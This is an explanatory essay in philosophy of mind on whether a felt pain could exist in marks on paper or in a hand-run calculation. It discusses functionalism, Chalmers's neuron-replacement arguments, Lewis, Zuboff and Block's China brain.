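# Whether a mental state could exist in symbols or marks on paper

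## What is the question, and what could "a pain on paper" mean?

The question of whether a pain could exist in marks on paper arises from functionalism, a widely held theory in the philosophy of mind. According to functionalism, a mental state is defined by its functional role: what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. A human pain is some activity of nerve cells, but a creature made of different material could also be in pain if one of its states had the same role. Suppose that somebody writes down the whole pattern of causes and effects around a pain as a set of rules, then follows the rules step by step with a pencil. If the pattern is all there is to a pain, and the pencil work reproduces it, then there should be a pain that does not belong to the person doing the writing. Some philosophers accept this conclusion, while others think it is so clearly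 false that functionalism must be false too.

The question is whether felt pain could exist on paper, as opposed to information about pain, which hospitals routinely record there. Philosophers call a state phenomenal when there is something it is like to be in it, and the ache of a burnt hand is a standard example. The jerk of the arm away from the stove doesn't count, since a spring could produce the same movement.

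People who talk about a pain on paper can have quite different things in mind, and it is easy to slide from one to another. Six cases need keeping apart:

1. A description: the sentence "Anna has a burning pain in her left hand".
2. An unrun program: a complete set of rules for getting from each state of a brain in pain to the next, printed and bound, which nobody has ever followed.
3. A trace: the written list of states that a system passed through on one run, like the paper roll from an old adding machine.
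4. A hand calculation: a person carries out the program with pencil and paper, reading the last state, looking up the rule and writing the next state.
5. A digital computer that runs the same program.
6. A brain, Anna's for instance, at the moment when she burns her hand.

Nearly everyone agrees that the brain can be in pain and that the sentence cannot. The hand calculation is harder to judge because it is ink on paper, like the sentence, but works like the computer.

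The idea of a person working as a computing machine is older than the electronic computer. When the mathematician Alan Turing worked out in 1936 what it is for a procedure to be mechanical, he started from a person at a desk. The passage, quoted in Paulson's *On Turing machines* (2022), compares a man computing a real number to a machine with a finite number of conditions, and the man's paper to a tape with squares that can each bear a symbol. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing used the name "paper machine" for a person who follows written rules with pencil, paper and eraser. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, lists the person with the pencil alongside electronic circuits, Victorian gears and levers, and beer cans set out along a roll of toilet paper, since each can carry out the same abstract program. The person only has to follow the rules, not understand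 the symbols, so somebody could calculate Anna's pain from beginning to end without knowing that the calculation had anything to do with pain.

### Pain as a causal role

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple version of the role. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state and, unless a stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. If the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre) plays this role in humans, then humans are in pain when their C-fibres fire. A Martian with silicon insides can also be in pain if some other state plays the same role in it.

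The beliefs and desires in that definition separate functionalism from behaviourism, the older view that being in pain is being disposed to behave in certain ways. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, recalls an objection to behaviourism from Hilary Putnam, one of the first functionalists. Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors who are in pain but are disposed to behave, in every circumstance, exactly as people without pain do. They have pain without the dispositions that behaviourists identify with it, so pain cannot consist in behaviour. A functionalist can look beyond behaviour to how the inner states relate to one another.

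There is an obvious worry about circularity here, if pain needs worry for its definition and worry needs pain. Functionalists deal with it by defining all the states at once. Block shows how with a theory that he himself calls ridiculously simple: pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes brow-wrinkling. Put variables in place of the two mental words, and a creature *y* has pain, relative to this theory, just in case

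∃x₁ ∃x₂ (pin pricks cause x₁ & x₁ causes x₂ and loud noises & x₂ causes brow-wrinkling & *y* has x₁).

No mental vocabulary remains in the formula, which refers to pricks, noises, wrinkles and the causal relations between them. Block thinks the formula makes functionalism's weakness as plain as its underlying idea, because it seems so easy to conceive of something that satisfies the formula but has no pain.

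### A toy machine

A machine small enough to run in one's head makes the cases easier to compare. It has three states, C (calm), P (pain role) and W (wary), and two inputs, d (damage) and n (no damage). Six rules describe it completely.

| State now | Input d | Input n |
|---|---|---|
| C | go to P, output "withdraw" | stay in C, no output |
| P | stay in P, output "withdraw" | go to W, output "guard" |
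| W | go to P, output "withdraw" | go to C, no output |

If the machine starts in C and receives the inputs n d d n n, its trace is C C P P W C, and it outputs "withdraw" twice and "guard" once.

Nobody thinks this machine feels pain. P has its label because damage leads to it and withdrawal goes with it, which is a very faint likeness to real pain. Nothing in the table corresponds to a belief that something is wrong or a desire for it to stop. Block makes a similar point about a vending machine with two internal states, which could be labelled a desire for a dollar and a desire for fifty cents. No functionalist would say that the machine desires anything; functionalists make an analogous claim about a much more complex table.

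A table like this for a person in pain would be very complex, because each of its states is a total state, which includes whatever else that person is seeing, remembering and wanting at the time. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) therefore treats a state as a row of components, each with a rule that fixes its next value from the old row and the input. Even one of his examples that isn't meant to model a brain, with 1,000 components and ten possible values for each, has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible total states.

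The toy machine shows that "same functional role" can mean more than one thing. In both C and W, d sends the machine to P with the output "withdraw", and n sends it to C with no output. Someone who saw only the later outputs could never tell which of the two states the machine had been in. W is a distinct state only because of its typical cause, the end of a spell of damage. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) describe an earlier construction of theirs that sorts states purely by the outputs they would lead to under every possible series of inputs. By that standard C and W are one state, and the machine has two states, not three. Kanai and Ma now think the standard is too coarse for consciousness, since it ignores everything between the inputs and the outputs.

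### Simulating, implementing and instantiating

One system simulates another when someone can read the first system's states as representing the second's. Kanai and Ma point out that this depends on conventions that the reader supplies. A climate model simulates a storm because people read certain numbers in it as pressures and wind speeds. In this sense, a row of coloured cards could simulate the toy machine, given a key that pairs the colours with C, P and W.

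Implementing asks for more. In Chalmers's account, each rule of an abstract machine has the form

(S, I) → (S′, O′),

where S is the present state, I the input, S′ the next state and O′ the output. A physical system implements the machine if there is a mapping *f*, from its physical states, inputs and outputs to the abstract ones, under which every rule holds as a causal fact. That is, whenever the system is in a physical state *s* with *f*(*s*) = S and receives an input *i* with *f*(*i*) = I, this reliably causes it to go into a state that *f* maps to S′ and to produce an output that *f* maps to O′.

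The toy machine has six such conditions. Suppose a box has a dial that can rest at left, middle or right, and these positions stand for C, P and W. A blow on the lid counts as d, and a minute without a blow counts as n. If a blow reliably moves the dial from right to middle and sounds a "withdraw" buzzer, the box meets the condition for W and d and has five more to meet.

The word "reliably" makes implementation depend on what philosophers call counterfactual structure, the facts about what a system would have done had its states or inputs been different. The run above uses only five of the six rules. Damage never arrives while the machine is in W, so a box that ignored blows whenever its dial stood at the right would have left the same trace, C C P P W C, without implementing the machine. Kanai and Ma's definition of implementation likewise requires the match to hold across the whole range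 of inputs, not only in the run that happened.

Chalmers's bare definition allows more things to count as inputs. Anna's d is a burn, while in a hand calculation d is a letter on a list, and a mapping can pair either with the abstract input. Chalmers remarks that restrictions on this part of the mapping are generally useful, but he includes none in the definition.

To instantiate something is to be a real case of it, as a burning log is a real case of fire. A system can implement a program that models a thing without instantiating the thing. For example, a computer can run a model of a furnace without heating the room. Chalmers uses the example of digestion: a working stomach implements some computation, but his desktop computer could implement the same one without digesting anything, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion.

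Other examples go the opposite way. In a 1982 exchange with John Searle in The New York Review of Books, Daniel Dennett observed that a computer with the right connections to an oil refinery controls the refinery rather than simulating control of it. Controlling something means having the right effects on it in the right circumstances, and a running program attached to sensors and valves has those effects.

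Computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for a mental state, treats pain as more like control than digestion. Chalmers holds that there is a class of computations such that anything that implements one of them has a mind. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, replied that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but that computation cannot implement it. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, had already argued that carrying out a program is never enough by itself for a state to be about anything. Kanai and Ma are more cautious than all three. They do not claim that computation is sufficient for consciousness, but they argue that calling a system a simulation leaves the matter open, and that anyone who denies it consciousness has to name the structure it lacks. The observation that simulated water gets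 nothing wet shows that a simulated brain is not a second biological brain, which nobody had claimed, but it does not identify a missing structure.

### Why functionalists leave out unrun marks

None of this supports attributing pain to the sentence about Anna or the program on the shelf. A functional role is a causal role. On the simple theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody is in pain at a given moment if and only if they are in a state that is playing that role at that moment. The printed table above has the letters P and W in the same row, but the ink for P does not cause the ink for W. A printer or a screen put both of them there. Damage does not lead to P either. If somebody tore the page in half, no part of it would go into a new state in which it tended to withdraw.

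Written sentences can inform and upset people, and a vivid account of a burn can make a reader wince. But the reader winces because they understand the account, and the account was not caused by damage to anything that it is a state of. It therefore has a causal role, but not the one in the definition of pain.

Dennett and Searle, the two best-known opponents in the area, agree on this point. In their 1982 exchange, Dennett granted that a program, considered as purely formal, has no causal powers of its own, and said that it acquires them when hardware physically realises it. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) added that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add 2 and 2. He called this obvious and irrelevant, because defenders of machine minds make their claim about running programs. Kanai and Ma reach the same verdict about a computer file containing a complete map of the connections in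 a brain, because nothing in a static file goes through the changes that the map describes. The objection that a book cannot be in pain is therefore directed at a view that functionalists do not hold.

The hand calculation is a harder case, because the ink is just as inert there. Schweizer describes working through a machine table himself, drawing the tape afresh at each step, and he insists that no drawing causes the next one. He makes the next drawing because he understands the instructions and chooses to follow them. Yet he regards this as a model case of implementing a program, and he concludes that Chalmers is wrong to require reliable causation. He would also count it as implementation if a person tossed a coin before every step, intending to follow the rule only on heads, and the coin happened to land heads every time.

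Schweizer seems to be wrong about the ordinary case. In a hand calculation, the ink for P helps to cause the ink for W, because the person reads the P, and if she had read C there instead, with the same input n, she would have written C. The ink acts indirectly, through light and the person's eye and brain, but it is still a cause, just as a memory cell in a computer affects other cells only through the circuits between them. The coin-tosser is a better example for Schweizer. Her marks come out right, but at each step they could easily have come out wrong. Anyone who sides with Chalmers therefore has to deny that she implemented the program at all, which is awkward because her page is identical to that of someone who actually did the calculation.

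Schweizer is right, though, that the marks would do nothing without the person. Block allows for this in a note, where he writes that the states of a Turing machine, strictly speaking, need not cause one another. The conditionals in the table must be true of the system, but an agent outside the machine can make them true. One can also count the agent as part of the machine. Either way, a functionalist who finds a pain in a hand calculation attributes it to a person working with a rulebook, a pencil and a growing pile of sheets, not to a sheet of paper. Once she has finished, the pile is only a trace of that work, and whether it has any experience is a separate question.

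## Why would a calculation done by hand be a candidate for feeling anything?

A person following a rulebook can make one set of marks lead to the next as a program requires. A functionalist could attribute pain to that process, but this is not itself a reason to think that anything hurts. The reasons come from animals and people. Animals with quite different nervous systems seem to feel pain, and some philosophers argue that a person would still feel it if electronic parts gradually replaced her neurons (nerve cells). If they are right, it is hard to say which change of material, from neurons to pencil marks, would have to end the pain.

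### Pain in different bodies

In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam argued for functionalism by pointing out that very different animals seem to feel pain, including octopuses, whose nervous systems are laid out very differently from ours. If pain were a single kind of brain state, people, octopuses and all other creatures in pain would have to share a physical state that no creature without pain is ever in. Putnam thought it much more likely that they share a functional role, which different physical states fill in different species. Philosophers call this multiple realisability and often illustrate it with hearts. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026), a report on assessing artificial systems for consciousness, observes that whatever pumps the blood is a heart, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium.

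This is a strong argument against tying pain to C-fibres. It is much weaker when applied to marks on paper, because people and octopuses share a great deal, including neurons, a metabolism and a body that injury can damage. The octopus example shows that pain doesn't require a human brain, but not how different from a human brain a system can be and still feel pain. It therefore doesn't establish the broader conclusion drawn by the Co-Sentience Initiative, a project that collects arguments for and against consciousness in computers, that experience must depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Chandaria and colleagues also point out that a functionalist might take the role of pain to include effects on hormones and the body's self-regulation, in which case processing data would not be enough to fill that role.

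David Lewis, in *Reduction of Mind*, called himself a reductive materialist, meaning that he identified mental states with physical states, in particular neural ones. But he also wanted to allow for minds in creatures without neurons. His paper "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" describes two imaginary characters. The Martian reacts to injury much as we do, but his mind is hydraulic, and his pain is the inflation of cavities in his feet. The madman is a human in the same neural state as other humans in pain, but in him this state has none of its usual causes and effects, so he isn't at all inclined to prevent it. Simple functionalism implies that the Martian is in pain and the madman isn't, while a theory that identifies pain with a human neural state implies the reverse. Lewis thought that both are in pain.

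His solution was that someone is in pain if they are in the state that typically plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. "Pain" works a little like "the tallest building in town", which picks out different buildings in different towns. Among humans it picks out a neural state, and the madman is in that state. Among Martians it picks out the inflated cavities. A population is more appropriate if it is our own, if the individual belongs to it, if the individual isn't exceptional within it, and if it is a natural kind such as a species. The Martian's case meets all of these conditions except the first, and the madman's meets all except the third.

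So Lewis adds a population to the simple theory and drops the claim that playing the role is enough. This makes a hand calculation harder to place than the Martian. Suppose that a clerk calculates Anna's pain once, and that some state of the desk, the clerk and the papers plays the whole role of pain on that occasion. It isn't clear which population this system belongs to, since it isn't human and clerks' desks are not a natural kind. If thousands of clerks were running similar programs, we might treat them as a population, but then whether this desk was in pain would depend on what was happening at the others. Lewis's theory already has a consequence of that sort for people. According to the theory, a man in whom the usual human pain state plays the role of hunger is in pain because of how that state works in everybody else. If everybody else died, he would presumably be hungry instead,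 with no change inside him.

Lewis offers more support to the case for paper when it comes to feeling. Many people would grant that a calculation could have the role of a pain but ask whether it would also have the feel. Lewis (1983) denied that these are separate questions, both in the closing paragraphs of "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" and in its postscript. On his view, being pain and feeling painful are the same thing, so a theory of what makes a state a pain is already a theory of how it feels.

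An opponent may reply that the clerk's rulebook must leave something out, because nobody could learn what a pain is like by reading it. Lewis considered the same argument about the yeast spread Vegemite. No amount of physical or functional information will teach you what Vegemite tastes like if you have never tried it. But he thought that the first mouthful gives you abilities, such as recognising and imagining the taste, and not a missing piece of information. On that view, the clerk's ignorance of how Anna's burn feels is no evidence that the rules are incomplete.

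### Replacing the neurons

None of this will persuade someone who doubts that the Martian feels anything. Chalmers (1995) thought the debate had reached this kind of stand-off, with each side relying on its own intuitions about strange creatures. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, he proposed starting with someone both sides agree is conscious and changing that person very slowly.

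Chalmers argues for the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that if a system has experiences, then any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind. The organisation is the pattern of dependence among the system's components, inputs and outputs. The grain is fine enough when the organisation determines everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, Chalmers usually describes the organisation at the level of single neurons. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, since otherwise a sleeping twin would count as a match for someone who is awake.

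If the principle is false, there could be a robot with the same organisation as Chalmers's brain, built from silicon chips, that feels nothing. This would be a case of absent qualia, where "qualia" means the felt qualities of experience. Chalmers describes a series of systems that leads from himself to the robot. In the first, a chip replaces one neuron. Tiny converters pick up incoming electrical and chemical signals, the chip works out what the neuron would have done, and more converters send the result on in a form that the other neurons can use. Then a chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, and the two chips can communicate directly. The silicon region spreads until there are no neurons left. Each chip does for the rest of the brain exactly what its neuron did, so the person's behaviour is the same at every stage.

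Chalmers imagines having a throbbing headache while he watches a basketball game, with players in bright red and yellow and a shouting crowd. The robot at the far end of the series is assumed to have no headache, so somewhere along the way it either stops abruptly or fades, unless the assumption is wrong and the headache stays.

If experience stops abruptly as neurons are replaced with chips, then replacing a single neuron can end it entirely. Switching between that neuron and its chip would turn a person's consciousness on and off. Chalmers doubts that the laws of nature contain such a jump, since the effects of small changes elsewhere in fundamental physics pass through intermediate values. The jump's location would also be arbitrary, and replacing parts of the neuron could narrow it down to a few molecules. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, finds the switching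 less absurd than it sounds, because some evidence suggests that ordinary consciousness consists of separate frames, with gaps that nobody would be there to notice. But this doesn't explain why the jump should come at one neuron rather than another.

Fading is the more interesting possibility. Chalmers calls a system about halfway along the series Joe. Joe sees a faded pink where the original person saw bright red, and has only a mild twinge where that person had a throbbing headache. He still complains about the headache, because his organisation is the same. His reasoning is sound, and insofar as judgments are a matter of how a system functions, he sincerely judges that his head is throbbing. No amount of attention will correct him. When someone falls asleep, their experience fades, but their functioning changes too. People who deny that they are blind can be badly wrong about their own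 experience, but their capacity to form beliefs is impaired. Joe would be a rational and attentive person who was wrong about nearly everything he felt, and Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that there is no such person. If Joe's headache is as bad as he says, there is no reason to think that it goes away later in the series.

John Searle described a different patient, who notices that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's head could amount to this horror. The remaining neurons are doing what they always did, and nobody supposes that the chips have started having terrified thoughts.

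A second thought experiment, about dancing qualia, aims to show that the kind of experience stays the same as well. Chalmers imagines that his silicon duplicate sees blue where he sees red. If the series between them is divided into ten equal stages, two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably in experience, although only a tenth of the brain differs between them. The silicon version of that tenth is then installed in the first of these two people as a backup, with a switch. Each flip of the switch would change what he sees, from red to something bluer or back, as he looked straight at it. Yet he would notice nothing, since the rest of his brain would carry on as before. Chalmers adds that if experience could change so easily without a change in judgment, our own qualia might be dancing now, because the molecules in our neurons change all the time.

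Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, is not persuaded. He sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real difference in experience if what reaches the front of the brain is exactly the same before and after the switch. Chalmers used to consider the dancing argument the stronger of the two, but Mogensen reports that he now prefers the fading argument.

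### Could the headache go without Joe being wrong?

Joe is supposed to be a healthy, rational person. Ned Block has objected that if Joe's qualia really have faded, he isn't one, because the processes by which he introspects are failing completely. Chalmers says that Joe's processes work as well as anybody's because they have the same functional organisation. But the dispute is over whether functional organisation settles such things, so Chalmers can't assume that it does. A sceptic gives no weight to the robot's report that its head hurts. Joe's report comes from an organisation just like the robot's, so the sceptic needs some independent reason to trust it. Mogensen accepts that the assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis, but he suspects that someone will find one, since there is obviously something bizarre about Joe.

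His own reply to Chalmers, who set out the argument again in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), doesn't involve fading. Suppose that a headache is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it is essentially brain activity, much as water is essentially H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. When chips replace some of the neurons, the pattern stays the same rather than becoming fainter, but it becomes unclear whether the thing that has it is still a brain.

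Suppose that reasonable ways of using the word "brain" require anything between 40 and 60 per cent of the parts to be neurons. With 70 per cent neurons, the person definitely has the headache, and with 30 per cent, he definitely has no headache or any other experience. Between 40 and 60 per cent, it is indeterminate whether he has the headache. Every precise cut-off puts the end of the headache at an exact step, but different cut-offs put it at different steps, so there is no step at which the headache definitely ended. At 50 per cent, it is indeterminate whether Joe has a throbbing pain, and he definitely has no other experience, such as a twinge that he mistakes for a throbbing pain.

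This is a real gap in the argument, but anyone who relies on it has to accept that there may be no fact about whether Joe's head hurts, even while he is asking for an aspirin. Mogensen also relies on the view that conscious brain activity is holistic, which he calls plausible but controversial. He gives people who deny that pain could exist on paper a consistent position, in which a clerk at a desk would be far beyond the cut-off, but he doesn't show that pain is a pattern of brain activity.

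### Zuboff's version

In *What Is a Mind?*, Zuboff starts with a larger replacement and reaches a stronger conclusion. He imagines that during the night a surgeon replaces the left half of your visual cortex, which processes the right side of what you see, with a gadget of wires and transistors that has the same inputs and outputs. All the next day you treat the two sides of your visual field as looking alike and say that they match, because the parts of your brain that compare them and produce speech are in the states they would have been in anyway. Zuboff thinks it makes no sense to suppose that the right side nevertheless looks metallic or has gone blank.

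He replaces only half of the cortex because it is easy to imagine a complete automaton that functions like a person but has no experience, since nothing in it would conflict with the absence. But if experience depended on something other than function, such as a certain chemical, a surgeon could remove that chemical from one side only. Anyone who allows that experience could be missing entirely must therefore also allow that half of it could be missing in a person who looked for a difference and could not find one. Zuboff makes a similar point about pain by asking us to imagine feeling a pain in the right hand while being ready, in every way, to respond to it as a tickle on the sole of the left foot.

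Zuboff concludes that function determines experience as a matter of logic. Chalmers claims only that a law of nature links the two, and he allows that fading qualia are logically possible. Zuboff would therefore explain a headache on paper by what headaches are, whereas Chalmers would explain it by the laws our world happens to have.

Zuboff's argument doesn't seem to support the stronger claim. He asks how we could be sure that the patient will say the same things if his experience might be different, but we can be sure because of what we stipulated about the gadget. If someone replaces a clock's pendulum with an electric motor that drives the gears in the same way, we can be sure where the hands will point, although nothing swings any more. An opponent can say that the experience has disappeared just as the swinging has. Zuboff could fairly answer that people notice their experiences, whereas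 a clock's hands don't have to register a swing. But then he needs the premise that a rational person can't miss a large change in experience, which Chalmers needs too.

Zuboff also warns that a replacement must preserve more than the body's behavior. He imagines an empty shell that takes the place of the whole brain and sends random impulses down the nerves, and by an incredible accident the body goes on speaking and acting normally. He thinks there would be no mind there, because nothing inside the shell performs any mental function. He therefore recommends replacing the parts of the brain that handle speech, thought and movement one neuron at a time, so that the replacement keeps every boundary between functions.

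### From chips to pencil and paper

Chalmers extends his series past silicon by replacing each chip with a tiny agent, or homunculus, that receives the incoming signals, follows the rules for one neuron and sends the right signals out. The agents could also be people of normal size with radio links to the body. Next, one agent takes over a neighbour's job as well as its own and keeps a written record of the state of each component. This continues until a single agent runs the whole brain from its records. Chalmers concludes that if the causal organisation survives, "even if it is only among a system of marks on paper", there will be experiences. The agent shouldn't expect to have them itself, because it only facilitates the causal process.

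The series contains several kinds of change, and an opponent can accept some of them without the others. Replacing neurons with chips requires that a chip can do everything a neuron does for the rest of the brain. Chalmers is willing to replace the brain's other cells too, if they turn out to matter. He says his principle would still be true if no chip could do the job, because it concerns only systems that have the same organisation. That is correct, but it doesn't help someone who believes in pain on paper, because the principle would not then apply to silicon, and an agent working from written rules could hardly do what a chip could not.

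Someone who has accepted the chips has little reason to refuse the agents, since each agent still does one neuron's work at the neuron's pace. Giving one agent the work of several neurons is a bigger change, because components that used to act at the same time now act in turn, and their states are marks that do nothing until the agent uses them. The agent must also keep a copy of the old values until it has worked out all the new ones. Suppose two cards start at 0 and 1, and each must take the other's value. If the agent changes the first card to 1 and then uses it to update the second, both will end up at 1 instead of at 1 and 0. With the copy, each new row of marks depends on the previous row in the same way as each state of the brain depends on the one before. Zuboff's warning applies here too, since an agent that took a short cut to the final "ouch" and skipped the states in between would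 preserve the behaviour but lose the organisation.

An opponent can still refuse to go further, and has a better reason than before. While the agent is halfway through a row, the desk is in a state that corresponds to nothing in the brain. Chalmers's definition of organisation allows this, because it requires only that the states which do correspond depend on one another in the right way. But the opponent might think that experience requires many parts to act on each other at the same time. Chalmers can answer that the headache would then fade or vanish as fewer and fewer agents did the work, while the person went on complaining of it. The force of this answer depends entirely on how implausible one finds a case like Joe's.

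A calculation done by hand would also run far more slowly than a brain. Chalmers puts the number of neurons in the brain at 10¹¹. Suppose that a clerk could update one neuron every second, and that a simulation needs a thousand updates of every neuron for each second of the brain's time. One second of headache would then take 10¹⁴ seconds, or a little over three million years. Chalmers admits that the dancing argument doesn't cover a case like this, because a slow circuit wouldn't work normally in a fast brain. One would have to slow the whole system down first, which leaves open the possibility that speed itself affects the kind of experience, though he finds that idea arbitrary.

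The fading argument works better here. If the agent is at first quick enough to run the brain at its normal pace, we can then slow everything down by one per cent at a time, including the body and its surroundings. Reaching the clerk's pace takes about 3,240 steps. At each step the system does and says the same things in the same order, so if the headache faded, somebody would again be wrong about it. An opponent might insist that experience has a natural timescale, perhaps fixed by the physics of neurons, but that claim about what experience depends on would need its own support.

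### What a simulation would have to get right

Chandaria and colleagues distinguish three claims that computational functionalism rests on. The brain's relevant dynamics must be computable in principle. A simulation of those dynamics must be tractable, meaning that some physically possible machine could carry it out. The simulation must also preserve whatever functional organisation mental states depend on. They discuss these claims with computers in mind, but the same questions apply to a calculation done on paper.

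A person with enough time and paper can follow any program that a digital computer can run. Simulating a brain by either method assumes that what the brain does is computable. The Church-Turing thesis, in its original form, holds that a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by a systematic procedure. It doesn't imply that the brain's activity is computable, and Chandaria and colleagues follow the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini in treating that inference as a fallacy. The inference needs the further thesis that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system as accurately as one likes. Most scientists think that the brain is a classical system whose dynamics a Turing machine could simulate by standard methods. Hava Siegelmann, however, has argued that networks with real-valued connection strengths of unlimited precision could compute things that no Turing machine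 can. If the brain used such precision, its computation couldn't be done on paper, because a page has room for only finitely many digits.

In practice, paper fails on tractability. The estimate of three million years was for a single second of brain activity, and it assumed that the clerk could deal with a cell in one second, even though that cell may receive signals from thousands of others. A billion clerks working without delays or mistakes would need a little over a day, but nobody is going to arrange this. If brain activity depended on quantum effects in some important way, the resources needed for an exact simulation could also grow exponentially with the number of particles. These limits mean that real clerks won't cause a headache by calculation, but they have no bearing on whether one would occur if the work were done. The philosophical argument requires only that the work be possible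 in principle.

The two sides disagree about the preservation of functional organisation. Chandaria and colleagues sort theories of consciousness by the level of organisation each considers critical. If that level is computational, a correct hand calculation has everything consciousness requires. Other theories place it in the causal structure of the physical system, in the organisation of a living body, or in how an organism deals with its environment. A clerk could get every number right without reproducing any of these. Chalmers tries to avoid the disagreement by showing that whatever matters must survive when the pattern among the neurons does. His argument will persuade people who find Joe harder to believe in than a headache produced by calculating on paper, but others can keep their theories.

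## Does the strangeness of a mind made of paper or people count against it?

The replacement argument gives functionalists a reason to expect pain in the right kind of hand calculation. Many people instead find it obvious that nobody could cause a headache by writing, and conclude that a theory that implies otherwise must be false. Their argument is one of 42 collected on Computational Functionalism Debate, a website the Co-Sentience Initiative announced in November 2025. Vasco, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted the argument there and defended it in the comments.

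### The pen-and-paper argument

1. If computational functionalism is true, there is some program that a digital computer could run, and anything that carries out this program has a felt experience.
2. A person with a pencil and enough paper and time can carry out any program that a digital computer can run.
3. So, if computational functionalism is true, a person could bring about a felt experience, over and above their own, by writing.
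4. Nobody could do that by writing.
5. So computational functionalism is false.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and few people on either side dispute line 2. Most of the disagreement is about line 4, whose main support is that denying it seems absurd.

The website illustrates the absurdity with the example of writing out the feeling of "being you right now in this second". Somebody could start a thousand years from now, take a thousand years to finish, and produce an experience identical to yours that lasted no longer than a second. This version also assumes that a program could reproduce whatever matters in your brain.

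Simulating one second of headache by hand would take far longer than a thousand years. The estimate of three million years allowed one step for each update of a neuron, but a program might have to update every connection between neurons instead. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, puts these at about 10³ per neuron, or 10¹⁴ in a brain. If each connection is updated ten times, one second needs 10¹⁵ steps, which would take the clerk about 32 million years. With fifty steps to a sheet and sheets a tenth of a millimetre thick, the pile of paper would be about five times as high as the distance to the Moon. The step count is only an assumption, and a more detailed simulation could need far more steps.

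The Co-Sentience Initiative adds that an experience on paper would have no causal relevance to itself or to anything else, but this doesn't follow. If a functionalist is right that the calculation contains a pain, the pain helps to cause the later states, and so it affects what the clerk writes for the next several million years. It would still have no effect beyond the desk unless somebody connected the desk to a body, which is a separate objection.

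### A stadium, a nation and a book

The idea of using a crowd as a computer goes back at least to *The Game* (Dneprov, 1961), a short story by a Soviet physicist writing under a pen name. A professor persuades all 1,400 delegates at a congress of young mathematicians to spend a Sunday in a stadium, where each delegate receives a binary number, does a small sum and passes on the result. The next day the professor reads out a sentence in Portuguese, which none of them speaks, and tells them that they translated it into Russian.

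The professor says the game proves that machines can't think, since the delegates translated the sentence without understanding what they were doing. One delegate, Golovin, objects that they were acting as neurons, and nobody supposes that a single neuron has thoughts. The professor answers that the air in the stadium must then have been full of "machine superthoughts" that nobody there could conceive of.

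Golovin gave up too easily. The professor's answer makes his view sound silly, but no neuron in a translator's head can conceive of her thoughts either. A better objection would have been that a program for translating sentences has very little of a person's functional organisation, so even a functionalist might deny that the stadium was thinking. For the same reason, the game is a poor test of functionalism. It also concerns only thought, not feeling.

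The example philosophers discuss most comes from Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) and involves the organisation of a whole person. Block first imagines a robot with a body like yours and a crowd of tiny men in its head. Lights show them what the sense organs are picking up, buttons move the body, and a card on the wall bears a letter for the current state. Each man carries out the instruction in one square of a machine table that describes you. For instance, one waits until the card reads G and light 17 comes on, then presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Block then gives these jobs to the people of China, who numbered about a billion at the time. They communicate with the robot by radio and read the current letter from satellites.

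The nation does this for an hour. Block thinks an hour, or even an instant, is enough for the nation to have your functional organisation, because having that organisation depends on what the nation would do in other states and with other inputs. The nation doesn't have to show how you would react to a week of reading only the Reader's Digest.

A billion people probably wouldn't be enough for Block's nation, because each citizen corresponds to one entry in a table, and a machine with only thirty on-off parts has 2³⁰ total states, slightly more than a billion. Block can ignore the shortage because he only needs such a system to be possible in principle. But his nation is also unlike a brain, since at each step one citizen acts while everybody else waits. In Chalmers's series, by contrast, each agent did the work of a neuron.

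Douglas Hofstadter's 1981 dialogue *A Conversation with Einstein's Brain* describes an enormous book that records Einstein's brain as it was on one day, with a page of numbers for each neuron. To ask Einstein a question, a reader converts its sounds into numbers, follows them from page to page, changes entries following the book's instructions, and works out the sounds of his reply. The book is a program that runs only when someone does the calculations by hand.

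### What Block infers from the nation

Block concludes only that there is a prima facie doubt, one that further argument might remove, about whether the nation would have any mental states, especially felt ones. If a functionalist is right to identify a headache with state S in the machine table, then anything in state S has a headache. The nation can be in state S, so anyone who doubts that it could have a headache must also doubt the identification. Block calls this the Absent Qualia Argument.

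Block doesn't rest his argument on intuition alone. Intuition can be wrong, as it was when people found it obvious that the earth stands still. Block also concedes that nothing physical seems like a plausible place for feelings, "least of all a brain", so a brain seems no more suitable than a crowd of little men.

However, Block sees two relevant differences between the crowd and the tissue. First, we know from our own case that something with a brain can have feelings, which overrides any doubt that brains might inspire, but we have no such knowledge about systems run by little men. Second, the robot, unlike us, was built to imitate people, so the best explanation of its screams is that its designers copied ours, while pain is usually the best explanation of a person's screams.

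The second difference matters for paper because Anna's program is a copy of Anna. If the clerk's calculation ends with the word "ouch", that alone is very weak evidence of pain. But a copy can also be a real instance of what it copies, as an artificial heart is. Somebody designed the robot, which makes its behaviour less useful as evidence but is not evidence that it feels nothing.

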